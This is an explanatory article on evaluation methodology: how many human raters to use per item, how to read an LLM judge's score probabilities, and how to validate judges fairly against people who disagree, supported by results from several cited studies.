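If 30% of people would call a response unsafe, three raters will all agree 37% of the time, nearly always on "safe". Ten raters will all agree only about 3% of the time. If only 10% of people would call the response unsafe, it takes 29 raters to bring the chance that they all agree below 5%. In the 30% case, the majority vote of three raters is "unsafe" about 22% of the time, so a second team with three new raters could easily publish a different label.

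Measuring how raters split takes more raters than noticing that they disagree. With ten raters, the standard error of a 30% share is about 14 percentage points, too large to distinguish a 30% minority from an even split. With 100 raters, it is under five points. ChaosNLI, a dataset published by Nie, Zhou and Bansal in 2020, has 100 labels for each of about 4,600 inference examples. The raters disagreed substantially on a noticeable number of them.

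The more raters there are, the more likely it is that at least one clicks the wrong label. If each rater has a 5% chance of doing so, ten raters who all agree will give at least one wrong label about 40% of the time. A nine-to-one result is therefore weak evidence of real disagreement unless the person who disagreed gives the same answer again or can explain it.

### More items or more raters per item

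A project with a budget for 1,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 1,000 items, or ten for each of 100. For an average score, basic statistics favours more items. If each rating comes from a different person, the variance of the average is

*V*(items) / *N* + *V*(ratings) / (*N* × *K*)

*N* is the number of items and *K* is the number of raters per item. *V*(items) is the variance in true quality between items, and *V*(ratings) is the variance between ratings of the same item. With a fixed budget, *N* × *K* doesn't change, so the error from *V*(ratings) stays the same, and only more items can reduce the error from *V*(items).

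*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found in practice that rankings of systems were consistently more stable when each document got one rating than when half as many documents got two. This result doesn't cover larger numbers of raters, and one rating per item can't show whether people disagree.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) tested up to 500 raters per item in simulations based on real datasets. They gave one simulated model the same pattern of answers as people and randomly altered a share of the other model's answers. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably show that the first model was better. The table gives results for three of their datasets, with 30% of the answers altered. Brackets show how many raters per item worked best for that total number of ratings.

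| Dataset | Comparing majority labels | Comparing full label distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings (1) | 1,000 ratings (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings (1) | 500 ratings (80) |
| Offensive comments, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings (2) | 1,000 ratings (140) |

The best design depends on what is being compared. For majority labels, adding items usually helped more than adding raters, except in a dataset with twelve categories. For the full range of opinion, adding raters helped. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise found that collecting up to 100 responses per item could make comparisons more reproducible for the same budget. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google Research, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that projects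 often need more than ten.

The larger rater counts in the table would make a poor benchmark. With a budget of 500 ratings, 80 raters per item leaves only about six conversations, too few to cover the ways a chatbot might be unsafe. This problem doesn't arise in the simulation because it draws all items from one fitted distribution. The advantage of very large panels also depends on the statistic, because the simulation's confidence intervals for full distributions were narrowest with five to seven raters per item in these three datasets. Pandita and colleagues haven't tested their recommendations on newly collected data.

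The simulation also treated every rating as independent, although real raters usually label many items. A strict rater makes all of those items look worse, and having the same person rate more items doesn't average this out. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) therefore resampled real ratings in two ways, either drawing raters separately for each item or keeping the same raters across items. The table shows how many ratings each method required when they altered 20% of the weaker model's answers.

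| Dataset and comparison | Raters drawn separately | Same raters across items |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, majority labels | 25,000 | Not reached with 50,000 |
| Chatbot safety, full distributions | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments, majority labels | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxic comments, full distributions | 1,000 | 2,500 |

A team that ignores who gave each rating can therefore think it has enough data when it needs two and a half to five times as much. The exact budgets are less certain, because the chatbot dataset has only 43,050 ratings per question (123 raters for each of 350 conversations), so a sample of 50,000 has to repeat some of them. But ignoring raters plausibly leads to underestimating the data needed in any dataset where each person labels many items. Projects should keep an anonymous identifier for each rater, because the correction requires one.

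A mixed design can cover many items and still collect many ratings on some of them. With 3,000 ratings, a team could have three people rate each of 700 items, then collect 18 more ratings for each of 50 of those items. It should choose the 50 at random, not only from items on which the first three raters disagreed, so that it can estimate how often a larger group is split on an item that three raters agreed on. If the team also wants to study the most divided items, it should add them as a separate group and leave them out of that estimate.

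## Reading the full range of an LLM judge's scores

Finding out how people's ratings of a response vary can take dozens of raters. An LLM judge assigns a probability to every possible score each time it rates a response, and these probabilities might be a cheap source of the same information. Most projects ignore them and keep only the score that the judge outputs.

### From probabilities to a score

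A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a number or part of a word. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. When a judge is about to give a score from 1 to 5, most of the probability usually falls on the tokens "1" to "5". Dividing each of these five probabilities by their total gives the judgment distribution. With *p*(*k*) as the probability of score *k*, three numbers summarise it:

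mode = the score *k* with the highest *p*(*k*)

mean = the sum of *k* × *p*(*k*) over all scores

spread = √(the sum of *p*(*k*) × (*k* − mean)² over all scores)

The spread is the standard deviation. Greedy decoding, the usual practice, keeps only the mode. The table shows the effect on four invented judges.

| Judge | Distribution | Mode | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on 4, 40% on 5 | 4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
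| B | 60% on 4, 40% on 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| C | 100% on 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| D | 50% on 1, 50% on 5 | 1 or 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Judges A and B both report a 4, although B gives the lowest score a probability of 40%. Their means differ by 1.6 points. But a mean can hide just as much as a mode. C and D have the same mean, though C is certain of a 3 and D gives a 3 no probability. A project should therefore store the whole distribution, or at least the mean and the spread. In a safety test, the probability of the worst scores may matter more than the mean or the spread.

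### Averaging instead of taking the top score

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how useful the discarded probabilities are. Four LLM judges scored responses from 1 to 9. For each pair of responses, a judge earned one point if it gave the better response the higher score and half a point if it gave both the same score. The researchers used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all human judges had agreed. The table gives the results when the LLM judges scored each response separately and without first explaining their reasoning.

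| Judge | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 81.6% |

Most of the gain from using the mean instead of the mode comes from breaking ties. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's modes were equal for 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the mean earned 72% of the credit instead of the 50% given for ties. That accounts for 3.7 of the 4 percentage points gained. Llama's modes tied on 35% of pairs, and by the same calculation, breaking ties accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 points. So using the mean rarely overturned a correct verdict and mostly recovered small differences lost in rounding to whole numbers.

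Across all settings, the mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases. The gain was much smaller when a strong judge compared two responses directly, because this leaves fewer ties to break. In that setup, GPT-4o improved only from 89.7% to 90.5% on RewardBench.

The low end of the distribution is also informative by itself. Wang, Zhang and Choi scored each response by its first percentile, which is low even if the judge assigns low scores only a 1% probability. With Llama on MT-Bench, this rule reached 79.2%, well above scoring by the mode and slightly below scoring by the mean.

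A finer scale partly substitutes for averaging. When the researchers replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, rounding GPT-4o's mean to a whole number produced ties on 3% of RewardBench pairs, down from 16%, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.5%. But the accuracy of the unrounded mean fell from 88.0% to 86.7%, and that of the mode fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. This may be partly because models give round numbers more probability. On MT-Bench, with the 99-point scale, GPT-4o gave a multiple of five an average probability of 3.6% and a number next to one 0.2%. The mode can therefore jump from 80 to 85 when the model's underlying judgment has barely changed. A team that can read the probabilities can use the mean on a 9-point scale and does not need a finer one.

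### Why an explanation narrows the spread

Many evaluators ask a judge to explain its view before scoring. This makes the score easier to check, but it also changes the distribution. GPT-4o's average spread on RewardBench was about 0.8 points on the 9-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 with one.

Suppose half the explanations a judge might write call an answer concise and lead to a 5, while the other half call it incomplete and lead to a 2. Once the judge has written one of them, it is nearly certain of the matching score. Its uncertainty was about which explanation to write, and the probabilities of the final score no longer show it. In terms of variance:

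total variance = average variance after one explanation + variance between explanations

Someone who reads the probabilities after a single explanation sees only the first part.

The loss matters more for the mean than for the mode. When judges scored responses separately on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 with the mode. Nearly all of the gain with the mean came from the three small models, since GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points. But small models needed the explanation when choosing directly between two responses. Without it, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, worse than guessing.

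These results come from old models and one short prompt per setting. They don't cover newer judges that reason at length. They also don't cover averaging over many explanations, which would restore the missing part of the variance.

### When scores contradict direct comparisons

An LLM judge can score response X higher than response Y and then prefer Y when it compares the two directly. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often this happens on 10,800 pairs of responses. They also counted a conflict when the judge gave two responses the same score but preferred one, or gave them different scores but called the comparison a tie. With ordinary scores from 1 to 5, scores and comparisons conflicted on 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o.

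The method has the judge score from 1 to 100, takes the mean of the score distribution, and converts it back to the original range. This lowered the two rates to 14.9% and 22.6%. For the Llama model, averaging on the five-point scale lowered the rate to 17.1%, and the 100-point scale lowered it to 17.9%, so both changes seem to help.

Part of the improvement in consistency follows from how a contradiction is defined. If two responses both get a 4 and the judge prefers one, adding a random decimal to each score would remove the contradiction half the time, though it would create new contradictions wherever the judge had called a tie. More consistent scores are also not necessarily more accurate. On the five-point scale, the new scores were closer than the ordinary ones to the human-checked reference in 51.8% of cases for Llama-3.1-70B and 50.3% for GPT-4o, so accuracy hardly changed.

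Direct comparisons lose information in a similar way. Because judges tend to favour answers in a particular position, evaluators often ask twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Suppose a judge prefers X with 90% probability when X comes first, but prefers Y with 55% probability when Y comes first. This would be recorded as a tie, even though adding each answer's probabilities across the two orders gives X a clear lead of 1.35 to 0.65.

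*TrustJudge* applies this rule to sets of five responses and looks for contradictions such as X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. The share of sets containing a contradiction fell from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o. Accuracy also improved here, by 1.2 and 2.8 points respectively. Wang, Zhang and Choi found a larger gain with the small Llama model, whose accuracy on RewardBench rose from 56.7% to 73.1% when they combined the two orders before picking a winner.

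Coarse labels may also have exaggerated the advantage of direct comparison over scoring. Search researchers generally believe that language models rank a list of documents more accurately than they score documents one by one. Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) found in *Likert or Not* that this advantage shrinks when the model has enough relevance labels to choose from, and that for many combinations of model and dataset the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. That doesn't prove the two methods are equally good, and relevance to a search query is a narrower question than the quality of a chatbot's answer. But an evaluator who sees ranking beat a three-point or four-point scale should try a finer scale before concluding that the model can only make comparisons.

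### Does the spread match human disagreement?

If a wide judgment distribution showed which items people disagree on, a team could send only those items to a large human panel. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the spread of each judge's distribution with the spread of human ratings. They used 961 comparisons from MT-Bench and 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rate each response on five qualities. The table shows the rank correlations when the judges gave scores without explanations.

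| Human ratings | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench comparisons | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 |

These correlations are weak at best, partly because the MT-Bench comparisons have only about 2.6 human judgments each, too few to measure disagreement well. The near-zero results for complexity and verbosity are harder to explain. The researchers suspected that scoring the other qualities first had made the judges more certain about these two, but the average spread was similar for all five qualities.

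With a correlation of only 0.25 between the judge's spread and people's spread, the judge's spread is a poor guide to which items people disagree on. If both spreads roughly follow bell curves, sending people the 10% of items with the widest judge spread would catch only about 20% of the most divisive 10%, compared with 10% for random selection. Contested items can make up about a tenth of the total in practice. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines benchmarks for judges of software engineering tasks, and in the one for code summaries, people disagreed strongly on only 3% to 12% of items, depending on the criterion.

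The results are similar for emotion labels. For *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 40 answers per model for each of 2,000 GoEmotions comments. They measured the variety of labels with entropy, which is zero when all labels are the same and grows as they spread out. The correlation between model and human entropy was between 0.20 and 0.24 for four general models. A much smaller model trained on GoEmotions reached 0.47, although it may have seen some of the same comments in training.

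Even the correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 may not reflect uncertainty. The models could select several emotions per answer, so a model that always answers "joy" and "love" has high entropy even though its answers never vary. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was 0.216 at the most repeatable setting and 0.209 at the most random one. If random variation between answers had produced the correlation with people, it should have been weaker at the most repeatable setting.

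Better reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested 60 setups on three tasks. Models captured disagreement less well when they used reasoning trained by rewarding answers a program can check, perhaps because this training rewards finding one right answer. But simple step-by-step prompting helped models trained on human feedback. An explanation can therefore narrow a distribution and still help a model predict how people differ.

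A judge can also be uncertain for two different reasons. It may give "unsafe" a probability of 50% because there is good reason to expect people to split evenly, or because it can't predict what they would say. More human labels would help only in the second case. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict how 100 annotators had divided on examples from ChaosNLI. The error in its predictions was about three times the difference between two random halves of the annotators.

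Lail then estimated how reliable each of the judge's predictions was and used a fixed number of human labels on the items where reliability seemed lowest. This removed 83% more error than labeling the items with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels did almost as well, so a team can start with that rule.

Disagreement between different models may be a better signal of human disagreement than the spread of one model's scores. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models with human coders in 14 studies and reports that models disagree with each other much more on texts that divide people. A split panel of judges is therefore a reasonable warning sign, though a unanimous panel is harder to interpret.

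### Nine judges, about two votes

If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Judges that make the same mistakes gain much less from voting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They labelled 1,000 examples from each of three ChaosNLI datasets, and a label counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

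effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset *r* was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Five judges were already worth 1.96, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
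|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

Without human labels, a team can't pick the best single judge, so a panel may still be a sensible choice. But a unanimous panel can still be wrong. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 examples, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Had the judges been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Using models from different companies helped little, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking for explanations raised the average correlation to 0.456.

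Kohli deliberately included many divisive examples, and a label that 45 of 100 people might have chosen isn't clearly wrong. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 examples where at least 80% of people agreed. Models could also make the same errors because they find the same examples difficult. Shuffling errors among examples with similar human disagreement reduced the correlation to 0.06, so human disagreement explains little of it. Some examples may still be hard for models in ways that this check misses.

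Panels can also agree on something other than what people care about. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 judges on answers in Indian languages. The clearest results come from five judges and three human raters who scored the same 1,182 answers. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters.

| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
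|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as strong as people's agreement with each other. If the judges had just been noisier than the human raters, they would have agreed less with each other too. On task quality, where raters could check whether an answer met stated requirements, the judges' agreement with people was 88% as strong as people's agreement with each other.

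Averaging the judges helped up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues compared panels of one to five judges with the average of two human raters and extrapolated to an unlimited panel. For linguistic acceptability, their results correspond to a correlation of about 0.25 for one judge, 0.38 for five and 0.40 for an unlimited panel. A third human rater, compared with the same two raters, reached 0.43. For hallucinations, the extrapolation implies that no panel would match the third rater, but the practical difference is small (0.43 for an unlimited panel against 0.44). On task quality, two judges were enough to beat the third rater.

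When the judges chose between two answers on health advice, they agreed with each other (kappa 0.445) far more than with people (kappa 0.128). This evidence is weaker because the dataset merged the labels of 15 annotators, so the annotators' agreement with each other cannot be measured.

### When the provider hides the probabilities

Some providers don't show token probabilities, and others show only some of them. Wang, Zhang and Choi could see only the 20 most likely tokens through OpenAI's interface. That covers a nine-point scale, but on the 99-point scale about a tenth of GPT-4o's probability fell outside the list when it scored without an explanation. Shorter scales are therefore safer when a provider shows only some of the probabilities.

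A team without any access to the judge's token probabilities can ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each score. Ten calls are enough to estimate the mean roughly, but not to estimate the distribution reliably.

| Calls | Standard error of a 40% share | Chance of missing a score with 5% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 points | 60% |
| 40 | 8 points | 13% |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.6% |

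In the emotion study, Inoshita and colleagues spent about $400 on 640,000 answers. But the texts were short, the answers were a few words long, and two of the four models were open and ran on university computers. Long conversations and written explanations would cost far more per call.

Sampling also requires the right temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of 1, the model draws tokens with its own probabilities. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between those probabilities, so at 0.5 a 60/40 split becomes about 69/31, and at 0 the judge gives practically the same score every time. Inoshita and colleagues pooled answers from four temperatures between 0 and 1, so their distributions are narrower than the models' own.

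If the judge writes an explanation before scoring, sampling it several times captures variation that reading the probabilities once misses, because each call produces a new explanation. But repeated calls can't remove a bias that affects every call, and the spread of their scores shouldn't be mistaken for a range of human opinions.

A judge's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy, though asking for it would be easier than reading the full range of its scores. Lail tested this by giving a judge descriptions of 500 imaginary three-sided dice and asking it to predict 100 rolls of each. When the description contained no information about the die, the judge's average confidence in its prediction was 90.9 out of 100. When the description gave a weak hint that the die was weighted, average confidence dropped to 0.4, although the predictions were about equally far off. With strong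 descriptions, the predictions were almost perfect, but average confidence was only 14.8.

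## Testing an LLM judge against people who disagree

A judge's spread and stated confidence don't show how well its scores match people's, so a team has to compare the judge's scores with people's directly, usually by measuring its agreement with the pooled labels of several people. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) validated three LLM judges this way, one for each quality to be scored. The judge for memorization reached a kappa of 0.77 with the pooled labels of five experts, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. Results for the other two qualities were similar, and the paper cites them as support for using the judges to score the whole benchmark.

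This procedure can mislead in two ways. The rating form may force people to pick one answer when they find several reasonable. The procedure also compares the judge with a pooled label but compares people only with each other. Both problems matter most for items on which people disagree.

### When both answers seem reasonable

The comment "Nice parking, genius" could be a mild insult or friendly teasing. Many people would accept either "yes" or "no" if asked whether it is toxic, but a yes/no form doesn't let them say so. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) models such ratings in two steps. First, each rater has a response set, which contains every option they consider reasonable. Then, if the form allows only one answer, the rater picks from that set by habit, such as answering "no" when in doubt. People and language models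 may differ in how they pick.

The table shows invented ratings of the parking comment. The percentages are shares of raters for people and shares of repeated runs for the judges.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Answers "toxic" if forced | Includes "toxic" in the response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
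| Judge A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge A has the same response sets as the people. It looks too strict on the forced question only because, when both answers are reasonable, it picks "toxic" 80% of the time and people pick it 20% of the time. Judge B would do better in the usual validation because its forced answers match the people's perfectly, but it never treats both answers as reasonable.

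More raters wouldn't reveal the mistake. If *f* is the share who answer "toxic" when forced, and β is the chance that someone who answered "not toxic" also considered "toxic" reasonable, then

share with "toxic" in the response set = *f* + β × (1 − *f*)

For the people in the table, β is 40/70, or about 0.57, and the formula gives 0.30 + 0.57 × 0.70 = 0.70. For judge B, β is zero and the result is 0.30. Without knowing β, a team that sees 30% of people answer "toxic" can conclude only that between 30% and 100% of them would accept it. Keeping the full distribution of forced answers instead of the majority vote doesn't help here, because the people and judge B have the same distribution.

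### What the wrong judge costs

Whether this matters depends on how the team uses the ratings. For a content filter, the team might block a comment if more than half of raters include "toxic" in their response sets. It would then block the parking comment if it used ratings from people or judge A, but not if it used judge B's. Guerdan and colleagues measure a judge's value as a filter by how often its ratings lead to the same decision as people's response sets.

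They also consider prevalence, the share of a system's outputs that have some property, such as the share of attacks that get a chatbot to produce something toxic. The error is the difference between the share the judge finds and the share people find. A judge can do well on this measure and still be a bad filter. If it wrongly blocks ten comments out of 100 and wrongly passes ten others, its estimate of prevalence is exactly right, but a fifth of its decisions are wrong.

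Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They compared judges selected by the usual agreement measures with judges selected by a measure based on response sets. This measure takes the difference between the share of people and the share of judge runs that include each option, squares it, adds the squares across options, and averages the totals over items. For the parking comment, the total is 0 for judge A and 0.17 for judge B (0.4² for "toxic" plus 0.1² for "not toxic"). Judges chosen in the usual way performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In one example from the guide to the study's code, o3-mini was the best judge but came only fourth when the researchers used forced answers.

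The 31% is the worst case, and it depends on assumptions about the raters. The datasets contained only forced human answers, so the researchers reconstructed the response sets using a range of values for β. Each reconstruction used the same value for every item in a task, but real raters are unlikely to be that uniform. More people would surely accept both answers for an ambiguous joke than for an unmistakable slur. The experiment is therefore good evidence that using forced answers can lead to choosing the wrong judge, but weaker evidence of how much a typical project loses.

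The guide first recommends removing ambiguity where possible, by telling raters how to resolve unclear cases or by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie". Where that isn't possible, raters should tick every answer they find reasonable. A team that already has forced answers can collect both kinds of answer for about 100 items, estimate β from them and apply it to the rest. If it can't do this, it can try several values of β and check whether the same judge always comes out best. As a last resort, the guide recommends comparing the distributions of forced answers using Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is better than comparing majority labels but can't recover the missing information.

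Ticking several answers may be easier than choosing one on a yes/no form, though it probably takes longer when there are many options. According to the guide, even hastily completed response sets are useful for ranking judges, because every judge is compared against the same human data, errors included, but they are less suitable for measuring how good the top-ranked judge is.

Response sets also depend on each rater's cut-off. One person may tick an answer that is barely defensible, while another ticks only answers that seem likely. A team could see how much these cut-offs vary by asking a few raters to score each option's plausibility from 0 to 100.

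### Comparing the judge with a person on equal terms

A pooled label contains less random error than one person's rating, and is therefore easier to agree with. If any two people's ratings have a correlation of *r*, and their errors are independent and equally large, one more such person has this correlation with the average of *K* others:

correlation with the pool = *r* × √(*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*))

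If human raters correlate with each other at *r* = 0.50, a judge exactly as good as one more human rater would score 0.65 against a pool of six. An evaluator who compared the two figures could easily conclude that the judge is better than a human rater.

The study of scientific laws compared its judges with people in this lopsided way, but it also compared them with individual experts, which is fairer. Those kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, about the same as the experts' kappas with each other across the three qualities, so the study's conclusion probably holds. Au and Noronha also avoided pooling. On the 30 items that two people had rated, the judge's kappas with people were between 0.405 and 0.469, slightly higher than the two people's kappa with each other. Au and Noronha inferred that most errors came from ambiguous cases near the boundary rather than a failing judge. That may be true,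 but equal kappas don't establish it, because a judge can disagree with people as often as they disagree with each other and still make mistakes that no person would.

The more general solution is a matched human baseline, which scores a person the same way the judge is scored. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* applied this baseline to three software benchmarks and the LLM judge that did best in each original study.

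| Benchmark | Items | Ratings per item | Scale | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code in Java and Python | 1,163 | 3 | 1–5 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages, the notes programmers write to explain a change | 400 | 6 | 0–4 | GPT-4 |
| Readability of Java code | 124 | 9 | 1–5 | Mistral Large |

They first grouped the items by how much people agreed. For commit messages, "high" consensus meant that all six raters gave the same score, "partial" that the highest and lowest scores were one point apart, and "low" that they were at least two points apart. One of the two questions was how well a message explained *why* the programmer had made the change. The raters' overall alpha on this question was 0.69, but it was only 0.40 in the low group, which contained half of the messages.

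To calculate the matched baseline, the researchers compared each rater's scores with the median of the other five, then combined the pairs from all six raters into one alpha. Over all messages, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.75 with the pooled label, above the 0.69 between people but below the matched baseline of 0.78. On the contested half, GPT-4's alpha was 0.63, far above the 0.40 between people but close to the matched baseline of 0.57.

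The researchers also tried other ways to make the comparison fair on these contested messages.

| Comparison on contested "why" ratings | GPT-4's lead over people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the pooled label, people with each other | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 and a held-out person, each with a pooled label | 0.06 |
| The same, but separate groups of three raters select the messages and provide the comparison | 0.03 |
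| GPT-4 with individual people, people with each other | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 and a held-out person with the same five raters, who also select the messages | −0.04 |

Most of GPT-4's lead disappears in every fair version of the comparison. The 0.07 difference was statistically significant, but the 0.06 and −0.04 differences were not. GPT-4 therefore seems to have been about as good as a typical rater at judging these explanations. It was clearly worse at judging how well the message described *what* had changed, with an overall alpha of 0.41, against 0.65 for a held-out person.

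### Why people look bad on contested items

Choosing items *because* the raters disagreed creates a subtler problem, which remains even after matching the baseline. If three people score a summary 1, 3 and 5, the people who gave it 1 and 5 are each three points away from the median of the other two scores, and the person who gave it 3 matches exactly. On average, a held-out person misses by two points. A program that gives every summary a 3 matches the median of all three scores without reading anything.

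Some of these splits reflect real differences of opinion, but others come from a rater's momentary lapse. The selection guarantees that the panelists disagree on every item. The judge's scores played no part in choosing the items, so the selection guarantees nothing similar about the judge.

A control with only human raters shows how large this effect is. The researchers removed one person from the panel, had the remaining raters determine which items were contested, and treated the removed person as the judge. This person had not influenced the selection, so any lead over the panel couldn't be evidence of superhuman judgment.

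GPT-4-turbo seemed far better than people at rating whether contested code summaries contained the necessary information. Its alpha with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the matched human baseline was about zero. The control reproduced this lead when people took the judge's place.

| Lead over the panel on contested summaries | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, when all three raters differ | 0.43 | 0.43 |
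| A held-out person, when the other two differ | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo, when the same two differ | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The last two rows are the fair comparison, and in both languages the person's lead is larger than the model's. So GPT-4-turbo's apparent strength on contested summaries came from the selection. If anything, it judged them worse than one more human would have.

Selecting items by how much raters agree also distorts the comparison on unanimous items. If all six raters gave a message the same score, a held-out person matches the rest by definition, so the human baseline is 1.00. When the researchers let only the other five raters decide which commit messages were unanimous, the baseline fell to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", and GPT-4 was still significantly below it. For code readability, the same check cut Mistral Large's shortfall on the items with the highest consensus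 from 0.27 to 0.13, a gap that was no longer statistically significant. Testing a judge only on unanimous items will therefore make it look worse relative to people than it is, while testing it only on contested items will make it look better.

### Newer models as judges

The original judges were fairly old models, so the researchers repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The table shows alpha with the pooled label for six of the nine comparisons, over all items.

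| Rating | Held-out person | Original judge | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, "what" | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages, "why" | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Java summaries, content | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
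| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All three models scored significantly below the held-out person in all nine comparisons, and none beat the original judge in more than four. On the contested "why" ratings, they scored between 0.50 and 0.56. They would have appeared to outperform people if compared with the 0.40 between people, but they fall just short of the matched figure of 0.57.

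Surprisingly, much stronger models were worse judges, but some of the gap may come from the test. The newer models were given the original prompts, which earlier teams had selected because they worked well with older models. The original judges had also won a contest on these same benchmarks, so luck may have helped them. Alpha also penalizes a judge that ranks the items correctly but scores them all a point lower than people do, and a newer model may just have stricter cut-offs for "concise". Reporting a rank correlation alongside alpha would help separate differences in strictness from differences in judgment.

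Two systems that combine several AI agents, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, gave no consistent improvement either. They did best on readability, where CodeVisionary's alpha was 0.52 and SE-Jury's was 0.46, compared with 0.40 for a held-out person. But SE-Jury's alpha on the "why" ratings was −0.04.

### One number between random and human

Tables for every consensus group make it hard to rank many judges, so the researchers propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). A judge scores 0 if it agrees with people only as well as random scores do, and 1 if it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. HCA uses three average distances for each item, measured in points on the rating scale: *C* between pairs of people, *D* between the judge and people, and *R* between random scores and people. The random scores are drawn with the same overall frequencies as the human ratings.

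weight of an item = *R* − *C*, or 0 if this is negative

HCA = sum of weight × (*R* − *D*) / sum of weight × (*R* − *C*)

An item gets a high weight if people agree on it much more than chance would predict. In the researchers' example, all five scores are equally common and the judge gives each of the first two items a 4.

| Human ratings | *C* | *R* | Weight | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
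| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | not used |

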